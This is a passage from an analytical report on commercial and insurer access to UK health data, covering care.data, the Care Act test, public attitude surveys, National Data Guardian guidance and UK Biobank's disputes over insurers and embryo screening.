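HSCIC accepted all nine of Partridge's recommendations. It began publishing a register of releases and told the holders of all 777 current agreements to reapply under a stricter contract. It asked the holders of 596 expired agreements to certify that they had deleted their data, and planned audits to check. According to HSCIC's *Review of data releases made by the NHS Information Centre*, its auditors could halt the flow of data if they found a problem. HSCIC also planned a secure enclave, which it called a data lab, and intended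 to offer care.data only there.

HSCIC had less control over data it had already released. Three firms held records under four agreements that ran until 2015 or 2016. HSCIC asked them to delete the data early but could not force them to. Of the two reinsurers, RGA agreed and SCOR refused. Milliman, a consultancy that used the data for NHS clients, also kept its copy.

### The Care Act test

Parliament responded with section 122 of the Care Act 2014, which came fully into force in January 2015. The section let HSCIC pass on information under its general power only if HSCIC considered that doing so would be for the provision of health care or adult social care, or "the promotion of health". HSCIC also had to take account of advice from a committee appointed by the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England.

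This test of purpose applies to universities as well as companies. The government's explanatory notes to the Act, under *Section 122*, give planning health services and early research towards new treatments as permitted uses, so a drug company could still qualify. The notes exclude "solely commercial purposes such as for commercial insurance".

The restriction itself does not include the word "solely", and it is loose, because most companies can point to some health benefit. The previous year, HSCIC had approved data for a website that compared the prices of private medical procedures. Keeley called the website's benefit financial, but its owners could have argued that it helped patients get treatment. medConfidential warned that even a fast-food chain or a tobacco company could make a case for access under "promotion of health". The House of Lords had rejected an amendment that would have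 limited the uses to care and health research.

The officials responsible for the data disagreed about whether insurers could use it. Kelsey told the Health Committee that the new law would make any insurance use illegal. At the same hearing, Manning agreed that nobody could use the data to set an individual's premium, but he believed that an insurer could study chronic illness and life expectancy across its business. He also believed that SCOR's existing use, which included studying how cancer trends affected reinsurance rates, would still be lawful. He planned to ask the advisory committee and promised to be bound by its answer, although the Act only required HSCIC to have regard to it.

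Kelsey's reading fits the explanatory notes better, since the notes give insurance as the example of what to exclude. Manning's reading would have allowed much of what the actuaries did in 2013, because they had not priced any individual's policy. The actuaries do not seem to have considered the matter closed. IFoA's *Terms of reference critical illness incident rates working party*, for a later project, lists hospital statistics from NHS England among the data the working party planned to use.

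The test remains in force in a slightly looser form, and NHS England now applies it in place of HSCIC. The *Health and Social Care Act 2012*, as amended, allows releases for "purposes connected with" care or the promotion of health. The test governs what NHS England may release and is not a general ban on insurers using health data. UK Biobank, which sets its own access rules, later approved access for some insurers.

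### The opt-outs and the end of care.data

NHS England hoped to restart care.data in the autumn of 2014 with a trial in up to 500 GP practices. Kelsey set several conditions, including clear rules against using the data for insurance and materials that patients could understand. The trial was repeatedly delayed, largely over consent.

medConfidential found that NHS England's original instructions would have allowed HSCIC to extract the clinical data of patients who had opted out, despite the Health Secretary's promise to respect opt-outs. MPs thought the form on HSCIC's website was threatening, and HSCIC replaced it.

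In January 2015 it emerged that about 700,000 people had asked HSCIC not to share their data with others, and that it had not acted on their requests. One difficulty was that a blanket block could have interfered with services these patients still wanted, such as invitations to cancer screening. When HSCIC began applying the objections in April 2016, there were about 1.2 million, from a little over 2% of patients. This small share is a poor guide to how many people were content, because many had never seen the leaflet.

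In July 2016 Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published a review of data security and consent that proposed a simpler opt-out. NHS England closed care.data the same day, before the national collection had begun.

### How much of the failure was about companies

NHS England had already postponed care.data when the Telegraph published its story about the sale to actuaries, so the sale is less likely to have caused the programme's failure. NHS England attributed the delay to poor communication. Millions of people reported that they had never received the leaflet. The BBC's health correspondent noted that there had been no national television campaign, and that an explanatory video had appeared only on YouTube and NHS England's website.

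Companies had been receiving hospital data for years without much public protest, while an earlier attempt to centralise NHS records had run into trouble for other reasons. Presser and colleagues describe a 2006 campaign, The Big Opt Out, whose opt-out letter was widely downloaded. Many people evidently disliked a national database whether or not companies could use it.

GPs resisted partly because the 2012 Act required them to hand over records, while data protection law made them responsible for telling patients what would happen to those records. When Gordon Gancz, an Oxford GP, said he would not release his patients' records, the NHS threatened to end his contract, though it later withdrew the threat. According to minutes quoted by Information Rights and Wrongs, the data protection regulator thought that a GP who opted patients out without writing to them would also break the law. In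 May 2014 a conference of GP representatives voted overwhelmingly for an opt-in system. They also wanted a ban on selling the data for profit.

The case that commercial use of records caused public distrust is strongest for the spring of 2014. Patients learned then that hospital records had already gone to insurers, just after NHS England had told them that their data would not. The distrust spread to research that had nothing to do with insurers. Rosie Cooper, an MP on the Health Committee, told HSCIC that her father would have liked to contribute to cancer research, but that she had refused on his behalf because HSCIC was involved. Keeley argued that the public accepted medical research but objected to insurers and marketing firms, a distinction that later surveys tested.

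Kelsey's career added to the suspicion. He had founded Dr Foster, a company that analysed hospital data and sold the results, and the NHS Information Centre had bought half of it in 2006. Keeley asked whether such an enthusiast should be in charge of making the NHS more cautious. Kelsey accepted that he was an enthusiast and promised independent evaluation. There is no evidence that he stood to gain from care.data, so at most he appeared to have a conflict of interest as a decision-maker.

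Commercial access explains the anger over care.data better than it explains the programme's closure. The law restricted commercial uses by January 2015, but care.data remained stuck for another eighteen months, mostly because the NHS could not offer an opt-out that worked. Better publicity might not have saved it, because an honest leaflet would have had to tell patients that one in five past releases had gone to private companies and that HSCIC could not name everyone who ended up using the data.

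## What the public accepted from companies, 2016–2022

During the care.data dispute, Barbara Keeley distinguished medical research from commercial uses such as insurance and marketing, and later studies mostly support that distinction. More British people accept companies using de-identified records for health research than reject it, but far fewer accept insurers using them to set prices, and about one in six would refuse every company. The exact figures depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In 2022 the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service in England on the use of patient data, used such research to write guidance on judging whether a project serves the public.

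### The One-Way Mirror

The most detailed British study is Ipsos MORI's *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), which the Wellcome Trust commissioned. As a founder of UK Biobank, Wellcome had some interest in hearing that the public would tolerate companies. The study's advisory group was mixed, though, and included both a former chief executive of Roche Pharmaceuticals and the coordinator of medConfidential.

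In September and October 2015, Ipsos MORI held 16 workshops with 246 people. Half were full-day events for the general public, and the rest were for doctors, patients with long-term conditions, and members of a long-running study in Bristol. Participants discussed real examples of data sharing. In one, which closely resembled the actuaries' project of 2013, health insurers used hospital data and found that people in deprived areas were more likely to develop certain critical illnesses.

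Participants tended to apply four tests, always in the same order:

- Why: does the public benefit, or only the company?
- Who: can people trust this organisation to have the public interest at heart?
- What: are the data totals and averages, or records that somebody could trace to a person?
- How: are storage and access secure?

A project that failed the first test could not make up for it by doing well on the other three. Most participants took good security for granted, so a company would gain little support by promising it but could lose support if its security was poor.

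Ipsos MORI then interviewed 2,017 adults across Great Britain in their homes. Of these, 54% supported giving companies access to their health data for health research, and 26% opposed it. The interviewers told half the sample that some research needs a company's involvement and that the company might profit. In that group, 61% thought companies should do the research if it might produce new treatments, while 25% would rather lose the research than let companies have the data. About half of that 25% leaned only slightly that way. The firmest opponents are probably the 17% of the whole sample who did not want companies to have health data for research under any circumstances.

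Workshop participants put public benefit first, but when survey respondents chose conditions from a list, more wanted a ban on passing data to third parties (53%) than a clear intent to benefit society (43%). Respondents had already been told that the data were for research, so they may have assumed the benefit. Only 34% chose approval by an independent committee, the safeguard on which UK Biobank and the NHS have relied heavily.

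Ipsos MORI also tested the effect of safeguards by asking five groups whether the benefits of sharing data with companies outweighed the risks. When the question mentioned no safeguard, 49% favoured sharing. When it mentioned an opt-out, anonymity, controlled access or heavy penalties, between 56% and 64% did, with no statistically significant difference among the four. People seem to want to know that some protection exists, but a survey can't show which one a holder should choose, because a weak safeguard might reassure people as much as a strong one.

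### Drug companies, marketers and insurers

To test whether people object to drug companies as such, Ipsos MORI asked survey respondents about a study of a medicine's long-term side effects. It told half of them that a drug company would run the study and the other half that a public health regulator would. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average acceptability rating was 3.55 for the drug company and 3.65 for the regulator, and the difference was not significant. Workshop participants distrusted the profit motive, but most acknowledged that a regulated drug industry helps patients and needs data to do so.

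Respondents were less accepting of marketing, splitting almost evenly, 37% to 36%, on companies using NHS data to target health products. The example, a low-fat margarine promoted in areas with more heart disease, was fairly favourable to marketers.

Insurers had the least support. Only 26% supported insurers using de-identified NHS data to adjust health insurance prices to the risk of illness in different areas, and 44% opposed it. Even among people who supported companies using data for research, only 36% supported this use. Graduates were more willing than people without qualifications to accept companies in general, but not significantly more willing to accept insurers, so explaining the system better might not win insurers much support. Workshop participants said that insurers charged a lot and often refused to pay out, and that their business worked against the principle of a public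 health service.

Ipsos MORI recommended that data holders not allow insurance and marketing uses. The evidence that the public opposed insurance pricing is strong. However, the survey covered drug companies doing safety research and insurers setting prices, but not an insurer studying heart disease, so it does not separate objections to insurers from objections to pricing. The workshops provide better evidence of objections to insurers themselves, because participants wanted them to have no access at all, but the insurance example they discussed was also about premiums.

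Later studies found that people set similar conditions on company access. In February 2020, two citizens' juries in Australia considered whether government health data should go to private industry for research and development. *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* reports that all but one of the jurors agreed in principle. The Parramatta jury expected universities, government departments, drug companies and device manufacturers to have access. The Wollongong jury wanted a ban on reselling the data and an independent panel to approve each company's application. A 2024 systematic review, summarised in the commentary *Trust and trade*, found that people were most uncomfortable with commercial access for marketing and insurance. In eight recent British focus groups on health data for AI research, participants were sceptical of companies but would accept them where patients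 clearly benefited (*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*).

Germany is an exception on insurers. *Health data sharing in Germany* describes a survey in which about 57% of respondents would share their data with health insurers for medical research, compared with 43% for public research institutions. Most Germans belong to non-profit statutory insurers, which may explain the difference. The German result suggests that the British are hostile to a particular kind of private insurer rather than to insurance itself.

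### How the question changes the answer

Support for drug companies ranges from 30% to 68% across surveys that appear to cover much the same subject. *Exploring public attitudes to health data research across the UK* (2025), a literature review by HDR UK, the national health data institute, gives one of these figures. Another comes from a summary of existing evidence by Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that studies public views on the use of health records. *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports the organisation's latest survey, of 1,279 adults in May 2026. *Sharing health data for research purposes* reports the German figure, from a 2022 telephone survey of 1,308 people.

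| Source | What the question measured | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos MORI, late 2015 | Support for companies using your data for health research | 54% |
| German telephone survey, 2022 | Which organisations you would give access to: drug companies | 30% |
| NHS England survey, 2024, in HDR UK's review | Willingness to share data with drug and medical research companies | 40% |
| Understanding Patient Data, evidence summary | Willingness to share data for research by drug or medical technology companies | 68% |
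| Understanding Patient Data, May 2026 | Support for the NHS working with drug companies | 42% |

HDR UK describes the 40% as a decrease from the 54% in the Ipsos MORI study and connects it with scandals such as care.data. Public opinion may well have become less favourable, but these two figures can't show that because they come from different survey questions. Better evidence comes from Understanding Patient Data, which repeated its own question and found that support for the NHS working with drug companies fell from 48% in February and March 2026 to 42% in May. UK Biobank's data had appeared for sale in April, but many other stories about health data were in the news too.

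Adding an "unsure" option can change a result as well. An NHS England survey in 2024 found that 83% of people trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure, while Understanding Patient Data found in 2026 that 52% were confident that protections were strong. In a review of more than 100 British sources, Understanding Patient Data (2026) warns against comparing the two figures. NHS England let people only agree or disagree, while the later survey also offered "unsure", which 27% chose. About a fifth gave a negative answer in each survey.

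The contrast is sharpest on consent. Ipsos MORI told the other half of its sample that data analysis companies wanted to study large numbers of hospital records and that the NHS could not ask every patient. In this group, 54% would rather the NHS asked permission even if some research did not happen, and 34% would rather the research went ahead. This result alone does not show that the public rejects most large-scale company research, because people who spent a day on the subject often changed their minds. Workshop participants tended to demand consent every time at first, then found projects they wanted to go ahead even though asking for consent would be impractical. The Parramatta jury made no recommendation on individual consent because it thought consent unworkable for data of this kind. Deliberation gives people time to see the trade-off, but the organisers choose which examples and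 experts they see.

Averages also obscure differences between ethnic groups. In Ipsos MORI's survey, 64% of white respondents but only 44% of those from ethnic minorities preferred company research to no research. In a 2023 Health Research Authority survey cited by HDR UK, however, 36% of Black adults said private funding would encourage them to join a study, compared with 9% of white adults. Both results may be right, because people choose whether to join a study, while a company can receive their records without asking them.

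### The public-benefit guidance of 2022

The National Data Guardian's *What do we mean by public benefit?* (2022) draws on a public dialogue with more than 100 people. It covers health and social care data that organisations use without patients' consent for purposes other than treating them. It was not written for UK Biobank, whose volunteers gave consent, but Our Future Health, another British volunteer study, later used it.

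The guidance defines public benefit as a "net good" that goes to the public and is not outweighed by the risks. Whoever judges an application has to work through several questions to apply this definition.

The first consideration is who benefits. The benefit can go to only part of the public, even a small group, such as people with a rare disease, if the effect on them is large. A gain to the NHS also counts, since patients benefit indirectly.

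Members of the public next ask what the benefit is. They must be able to identify it, but not necessarily measure it. Better treatment is the obvious example, but exploratory research can also qualify, even if any benefit is far in the future.

Under the guidance, a use of data is unacceptable if its only benefit is a company's profit. If the public also benefits, a "proportionate" profit may be acceptable, and the company should explain openly how the two balance. The guidance sets no maximum profit and gives no formula. The questions to consider are whether the NHS has fair terms that recognise the value of its data, whether the company's progress will help patients, and whether the company will share its findings with others who can use them.

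Then they weigh how serious and how likely each risk is, and whether a safer method exists. Besides the risk to privacy, a project might worsen inequality, make patients less frank with their doctors, damage public trust, or produce results that someone could use against the public interest. Under the guidance, they also consider the harm of leaving the data unused.

In one of its illustrative case studies, a company wants records of 15 million hospital inpatients to test a tool that sorts patients by risk, but it does not know whether the tool will work or what it would charge for it. The panel finds a potential public benefit and asks for reassurance that the NHS would pay a fair price. It also sets review dates at which the company must show what the public has gained. If it becomes clear that the public will not benefit, the company loses access.

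The requirement that profit be "proportionate" is the weakest part of the test, because a company can't state its future profit from a tool it hasn't built, and a panel has little basis for calling that profit excessive. The panel can more easily check written terms, such as a price agreement or a duty to publish.

### One disease-risk model, two companies

In this invented case, a drug company and an insurer each ask an NHS body for the same de-identified records to build the same model, which would estimate a person's chance of developing heart failure within ten years. The drug company wants doctors to find high-risk patients and treat them earlier, partly with its own medicine. The insurer wants to price health cover. The table applies the National Data Guardian's questions to the case.

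| Question | Drug company | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | High-risk patients, the NHS and the company | The insurer and its low-risk customers |
| What is the benefit? | Fewer or later cases of heart failure | More accurate prices, with no clear gain in health |
| How does profit count? | The company sells more medicine, but patients may gain too | Profit is the main purpose |
| Is the gain proportionate? | Possibly, if the NHS gets a fair price and the company publishes the model | Hard to show, since some of the gain comes from charging high-risk people more |
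| What are the main risks? | The company may define "high risk" too broadly to sell more medicine | Sick people may pay more, and patients may tell their doctors less |

The drug company would probably pass with conditions, and the insurer would probably fail. The insurer's best argument is that accurate prices are fairer and help insurers pay claims, as the actuaries' professional body argued in 2014. A panel could count that as a benefit to a section of the public, because the guidance's list of benefits is not exhaustive. But the people who gain are mostly healthier than those who pay more, which is an odd result for data that patients gave to get care. The Care Act test might stop the insurer's application anyway.

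If the insurer offered to publish the model, give it to the NHS free and never use it for pricing, it might do better than the drug company on the first four questions, because the NHS would gain a useful tool at no cost. The panel's decision would then depend on whether it believed the pricing promise and could enforce it. Publishing the model would make enforcement harder, because other insurers could use it without making the same promise. They could also use the drug company's published model this way, so refusing the insurer would not remove the use conflict.

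The insurer's application might still fail because of concerns about public trust. In the guidance's case study, the panel treats the applicant's commercial status as a possible risk to trust in the NHS, and survey evidence suggests that the risk would be greater with an insurer. That concern is legitimate if distrust leads patients to withhold their data. But it also means that a panel can reject an applicant because its industry is unpopular, even after judging that the project has merit.

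### Attitudes and opt-outs

Surveys are a poor guide to how many patients would withhold their data. Most of the questions are hypothetical, and many respondents have never considered the subject. In Ipsos MORI's survey, only 16% said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about how companies use health data, and some workshop participants were shocked that companies were involved in healthcare at all.

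People are also unsure whether they have opted out of sharing their health data. In May 2026, 27% of Understanding Patient Data's respondents thought they had, while the recorded rate for England's national opt-out was 5.6%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered the whole UK and there are other ways to opt out, but the gap suggests a lot of confusion. Of the people who said they were comfortable with the use of their data, 41% also said they had opted out.

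Public reaction to Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, allows a rough comparison between what people said they would do and what they did. A third of respondents in England remembered news stories about the company, and 41% of those, or around 14% of everyone asked, said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* that the health minister James Frith, in a letter of August 2026, put the actual increase at about 60,000 opt-outs in four months, or roughly 0.1% of England's population. Opting out would not have kept patients' records off the platform, because NHS England classes the platform's current use as direct care, which the opt-out does not cover.

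People sometimes opt out in large numbers. In 2021, more than 1.3 million did so in a single month after news coverage of a new plan to collect GP records, which raised the national opt-out rate from 2.8% to 5.0%.

Among people who remembered stories about UK Biobank in May 2026, 43% said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, and 24% said they had not. Understanding Patient Data suggests that people still saw public value in the research. They may also have been expressing general support for the research, since stories about participants' data being offered for sale seem unlikely to have made many people more supportive.

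A low opt-out rate does not prove that patients approve of company access either. In the same survey, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out, and another 21% were unsure.

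## Insurers and an embryo-screening company at UK Biobank, 2023–2025

Insurers had the least public support of the companies in Ipsos MORI's survey, and UK Biobank had once promised to keep its data from them. It later approved several firms that build tools for insurers. When a newspaper reported this in 2023, UK Biobank defended the approvals. A separate dispute followed over Heliospect, an American company whose tools for ranking embryos drew on participants' data. Fourteen months after the newspaper's report, UK Biobank decided to stop approving insurance companies.

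### The pledge and the consent documents

When the UK Biobank project became public in 2002, critics feared that insurers would use it to refuse cover to people with particular genes. UK Biobank promised that insurers would not get the data. An FAQ on its website ruled out giving them any individual results and added, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data". The FAQ stayed online until February 2006, according to Das's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, the Observer investigation that started the dispute.

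The promise's reference to anonymised data was important because UK Biobank did not plan to give names and addresses to any outside researcher. A promise limited to identifiable data would have restricted insurers no more than anyone else.

The information leaflet that volunteers later received made a narrower promise. It said that insurers and employers would not get "any individual's information, samples or test results", but did not mention anonymised data. The leaflets and consent form did not name insurers among the private firms that could use de-identified data, or tell volunteers that the earlier pledge no longer applied.

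UK Biobank says the promise in its leaflet only ever covered information linked to a person's name, which is a possible reading but not the most natural one. A de-identified record is still one individual's information, and a volunteer who remembered the FAQ had no reason to think the promise had become weaker. UK Biobank also knew that research by the insurance industry worried people, because some respondents to the consultation on its early ethics framework had specifically raised it, as Barn points out.

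In UK Biobank's favour, it dropped the pledge before formal recruitment began, and an organisation may change its policy before anyone has signed up. Many volunteers had probably never seen the FAQ. But a sentence in the leaflet saying that insurers could apply for de-identified data would have made the policy clear, though it would have put some volunteers off.

### What the Observer reported

On 12 November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector firms access to its database several times between 2020 and 2023. The article described the recipients as consultancies and technology firms working on digital tools to predict a person's risk of chronic disease.

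ReMark International, an insurance consultancy, assesses the risk and terms of about a million life insurance policies a year. Its clients include Legal & General and MetLife. In December 2022, UK Biobank approved ReMark's project to develop an algorithm to predict disease and death. The project would use hospital records and smartwatch data to study how lifestyle and mental health relate to biomarkers (measurable signs of health, such as substances in the blood).

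Lydia.ai, a Canadian company that sells technology to insurers, wanted to give people "personalised and predictive health scores". A third firm, Club Vita, analyses how long people live. Its clients' interests can be opposite to a life insurer's, because pension schemes pay out more when their members live longer.

The firms received no physical samples, but it is unclear exactly what data they got. Project summaries suggested that they received records of individual participants' illnesses, lifestyles and biomarkers, without names. UK Biobank declined to give details. Metcalf and Sadowski could not establish whether the data included genetic information, which they argue calls for more openness than other kinds of data.

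The Observer did not suggest that any insurer had used the data to decide on an individual's policy. But its reporting does not rule out that insurers used the data to set prices for groups, which was the concern behind the anger over the actuaries' hospital records in 2014.

### UK Biobank's defence

UK Biobank replied on its website the same day. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023) quotes UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, who called the article "extremely misleading". He said that the data were de-identified, that participants had consented to commercial research, and that the projects were health-related research in the public interest. BioNews also reported his claim that UK Biobank had been "meticulously transparent" with participants. He said an expert committee with independent ethics advice had made the decisions.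 UK Biobank's chief scientist, Naomi Allen, said participants had signed up to help research into what affects health and longevity, and that these firms were doing such research.

De-identification addresses one particular fear by making it much harder for an insurer to look up a participant and raise that person's premium.

The argument from consent is weaker, since the leaflets' examples of commercial research were all about new treatments. UK Biobank cannot settle the matter by pointing to the law either, because, as Barn explains, its legal basis for processing the data is "legitimate interests" and the public interest in health research, not consent. Consent therefore matters here mainly as an ethical safeguard, so it is important what volunteers thought they were agreeing to.

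UK Biobank argued that more accurate assessment of disease risk would clearly be in the public interest, as would research identifying behaviour that people could change. Both are good reasons for a university or a drug company to do the research, but they do not show what the public gains when the researcher's customers set insurance prices. UK Biobank had judged the subject of the research without giving much weight to what the applicant would do with the results.

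The dispute soon reached the House of Lords, where a member asked in a written question when UK Biobank had decided that its assurance about insurers no longer applied. Viscount Camrose (2023), in *UK Biobank*, answered for the government on 27 November that the assurance had concerned identifiable data and still applied. His answer matched UK Biobank's reading of the leaflet, but he did not mention the FAQ, which had explicitly covered anonymised data.

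Another question was about how well UK Biobank complied with NHS England's statement that information never went to insurers without patients' consent. Camrose (2023), in *Medical Records*, gave an identical answer two days later, with no assessment of compliance or mention of NHS England.

The story called into question UK Biobank's judgement about who should see patients' records while it was asking GPs to trust that judgement. In October it had written to every GP practice in England asking for participants' records. BioNews reports that NHS England and the Royal College of General Practitioners had endorsed the letter, but that the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, had not.

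### Harm to people outside the dataset

Most of the argument so far has been about UK Biobank's half a million participants. Metcalf and Sadowski think this focus is too narrow, because insurance research mostly affects people who never took part.

They describe a "Person X", whose health data help train a risk model, and a "Population Z", which an insurer later sorts using that model. Person X may not belong to Population Z or know that it exists. Its members may not know that they form a group, since a model can combine traits that nobody would think to connect. Removing Person X's name does not protect Population Z, because the model works equally well without it.

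Their most concrete example is Parkinson's disease. In 2023, researchers who also used UK Biobank health records published a model that uses movement data to estimate the risk of Parkinson's up to seven years before diagnosis. Vitality, an insurance company and technology platform, already collects smartwatch data from customers and works with large insurers around the world. An insurer could in principle run a similar model on data that customers had shared to earn a discount for exercising. A customer with no symptoms might then pay more, or be refused a policy, without learning why.

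Insurers traditionally worry that customers know more about their own health than the insurer does. Metcalf and Sadowski also use the economists' term "inverse selection" for the reverse situation, in which an insurer with enough data may know more than the customer and can use that knowledge to choose whom to cover. Insurers reach no natural point where they have enough data, so the demand for population-wide datasets is likely to continue.

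The argument is a good reason to reject de-identification as a complete defence. Removing participants' names cannot address concerns about what a model does to other people. Participants' consent is also not enough, because Person X cannot consent for Population Z.

This is less conclusive as an argument for excluding insurers, because an insurer could read the Parkinson's study without applying to UK Biobank. Metcalf and Sadowski list other traits that research with UK Biobank data has linked to illness or early death, including unemployment, social isolation, living far from green space and not being a "morning person". As they acknowledge, academic researchers did these studies, and insurers can read them too.

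With direct access to individual records, an insurer can build a model around the information it already collects from customers and test how well it works before using it to set prices. Published papers seldom match that information so closely. Refusing insurers access would make these models slower and more expensive to build, but would not stop insurers from building them.

Metcalf and Sadowski conclude that biobanks should sharply restrict, if not prohibit, insurers' access. They do not show that any of the approved projects harmed anyone, and their examples mostly describe what insurers could do. Those examples are still enough to shift the burden of proof onto a data holder that claims a public benefit.

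### What better risk estimates could do for customers

The strongest reply is that better estimates can let insurers cover people they now refuse. An invented example shows how this could work and who would be left out. An insurer sells one-year policies that pay £50,000 if the customer develops a serious illness. Of its 1,000 possible customers, 900 have a 1% chance of claiming and 100 have an average chance of 11%. The figures ignore the insurer's running costs and profit.

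If the insurer cannot tell the groups apart, it expects 20 claims and charges everyone £1,000. If it can, it charges the 900 low-risk people £500 each and the 100 high-risk people £5,500 each, which probably prices most of the high-risk group out of the market.

Suppose instead that the insurer can already identify the 100, perhaps by an old diagnosis, and refuses them all. New research then shows that 60 of them have only a 3% risk and the other 40 have a 23% risk. The insurer could now offer the 60 a policy for £1,500. This would benefit the 60, who previously had no cover, but the 40 would be no better off and would now be labelled as higher risk than before.

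Research therefore widens cover when insurers have been refusing people because they know too little about the risk, and narrows it when that same ignorance has led them to charge everyone the same price. The Observer's evidence does not show which effect the approved projects would have had.

Insurers also warn of the danger of knowing too little. In the first case above, half of the low-risk customers might realise that £1,000 is a bad deal and leave. The insurer would then have to charge the remaining 550 about £1,410 each, which would drive more of them away. Metcalf and Sadowski quote the industry's name for this, a "death spiral". The danger is real, but it arises when customers know something about themselves that the insurer does not, so it is a better argument for seeing customers' test results than for access to the records of UK Biobank's participants.

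Too much information could also damage the industry. Metcalf and Sadowski cite Colm Holmes, then a senior executive at Aviva, who thought regulators would have to look at insurers' use of data. He said that if insurers priced each person individually, some people would not need insurance and others could not get it. Barn makes a similar objection on grounds of solidarity. Insurance works as a safety net because healthier people help pay for sicker ones, and healthier people may become less willing to do so as their own risks become clearer.

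Prevention is a more promising benefit, at least for life insurance. An insurer that learns which habits shorten life can reward customers for changing them, and it saves money when they live longer. But some of the traits that predict illness are hard to change. Someone who lives on a polluted road because the rent is low will not move when a premium goes up. An insurer could charge more for such traits without improving anyone's health.

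### The code on genetic testing

The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*, a review published in March 2026, describes an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) that limits insurers' use of genetic tests. The current version of the agreement dates from 2018. Insurers who follow it may not require or pressure anyone to take a genetic test. They may ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. Insurers have not applied to add another condition in over 20 years.

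Under the code, insurers also will not ask for genetic results that someone obtained only by taking part in a study, and will ignore such results if they see them. A UK Biobank participant therefore does not have to tell a life insurer about a genetic risk that researchers found.

This protects Person X well but does much less for Population Z. The restriction on predictive tests limits what insurers may learn about an applicant's genes. It does not stop them from building a model from hospital records, smartwatch data and blood measurements and applying it to their customers. ReMark's project used this kind of data.

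The code is also a voluntary British one. It applies to ABI members, and Our Future Health's *Genetic testing and insurance* notes that other insurers can choose to follow it. It would not necessarily bind foreign insurers who bought a tool from Lydia.ai in Canada. In the United States, according to Barn, some life insurers have already demanded customers' genetic test results and refused people because of them.

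Even in Britain, insurers receive some genetic information under the code. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024* (2025) counted 7,453 genetic tests reported to participating insurers since the previous report. That total includes both predictive tests and diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out an illness a patient may already have, so it does not show how often a genetic prediction affected a price. The government plans to review the distinction between the two.

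It also plans to find out whether worries about insurance stop people from having genetic tests or joining studies. If they often do, a holder like UK Biobank could lose more by admitting a few insurers and deterring participants than it gains from the insurers' research, even if no insurer misuses the data. Metcalf and Sadowski cite surveys in several countries that found considerable fear of genetic discrimination, but such surveys do not measure how many people stay away.

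### Heliospect and the ranking of embryos

In 2023 UK Biobank gave Heliospect Genomics, an American startup, access to its data for work on genetic risk scores. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate how likely someone is to develop a disease or have some other trait. Doctors could use them to decide whom to screen for heart disease, and fertility companies can calculate them for embryos.

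The Guardian's *Ethical minefield US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'* (2024) reported in October that Heliospect was charging couples to screen their embryos for IQ. An employee had described how couples could rank up to 100 embryos by "IQ and the other naughty traits that everybody wants", which included sex, height and the risks of obesity and mental illness. Heliospect said it had built its prediction tools with UK Biobank data. According to Barn, it claimed its methods could produce a gain of more than six IQ points.

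That figure came from the company, and Barn describes the underlying science as contested. But the ethical problem exists whether or not the scores work, because parents might pay for them and use them to choose embryos.

UK Biobank said that Heliospect had used the data for its approved purpose, to produce genetic risk scores, and was exploring whether to use its findings in embryo screening. This may well have been correct. A purpose limitation controls what a company does with the data, but a risk score is a finding, and UK Biobank's rules encourage researchers to turn findings into products. Heliospect could therefore have fully complied with its contract and still sold a service that many participants would find repugnant. British law does not permit parents to select embryos for high predicted IQ, so British volunteers had contributed to a service that no British clinic could lawfully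 offer.

Barn calls this a problem of dual use, meaning that the same research can serve both good and harmful ends. The data holder should ask about harmful uses before approval, when it can still refuse or attach conditions. UK Biobank's application form requires applicants to confirm that their research is in the public interest, declare conflicts of interest and say whether the output might be contentious. None of these questions is directly about what the company intends to sell. An applicant that wants to rank embryos ought to declare its output contentious, but the form leaves that judgement to the applicant, which has the most to lose from closer scrutiny.

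medConfidential's *Annex 4B* (2026) complains that the public version of the form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025, while applications for NHS England's data can run to tens of pages. It argues that decision-makers cannot take account of information that nobody requested. Length is a crude measure, since a long form can also ask the wrong questions. A single extra question about intended products and customers would have done more good here than several pages about methods.

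Excluding companies would not have solved the problem either. Barn describes a researcher who got access in 2015 to study the genetics of height, body mass index and cognitive ability, and later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which screens embryos. The company once offered to screen for variants associated with intellectual disability, but now screens only for disease risk and considers height and cognitive ability too controversial. An eligibility rule could not have excluded the company when the researcher applied, because it did not yet exist. A contract could have forbidden the researcher to use the results to select embryos, but other companies could have used the published results without signing one.

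### The ban of January 2025

UK Biobank changed its policy on insurers in January 2025. Its *Participant newsletter 2024/25* reported that the Access Committee had reviewed the policy and would no longer approve applications from insurance companies. The committee had first heard from the Participant Advisory Group and the Ethics Advisory Committee.

The newsletter did not give a reason for the new policy. It said UK Biobank had previously treated "the few researchers applying from insurance companies" like any others because they might do valid health research, such as assessing the risk of disease, but it did not say that this reasoning had been wrong. It also did not report what the participants' group had advised, although the group's view would be the best available evidence of what volunteers thought they had agreed to.

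The decision replaced a judgement about each project with an eligibility rule. UK Biobank now refuses insurers even if they promise never to use their results for pricing, so it no longer has to decide whether to believe them. The loss to science is probably small because few insurers had applied.

The ban's wording is ambiguous. The Observer's story was mainly about a consultancy and a technology firm, neither of which is an insurance company in the ordinary sense, so the ban, read literally, might not have stopped either of the projects that caused the outcry. UK Biobank may well intend a broader meaning, since it used the phrase "insurance companies" when it defended those approvals in 2023. A reinsurer probably counts, but it is much less clear whether a software company that sells only to insurers does.

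UK Biobank's 2022 access rules, written before the ban, recognise "affiliates", companies under common control that work on the same approved project. The newsletter does not specify how the ban applies to a health-technology company owned by an insurer or a university team funded by one. UK Biobank's old statement on tobacco, by contrast, covered researchers with industry funding.

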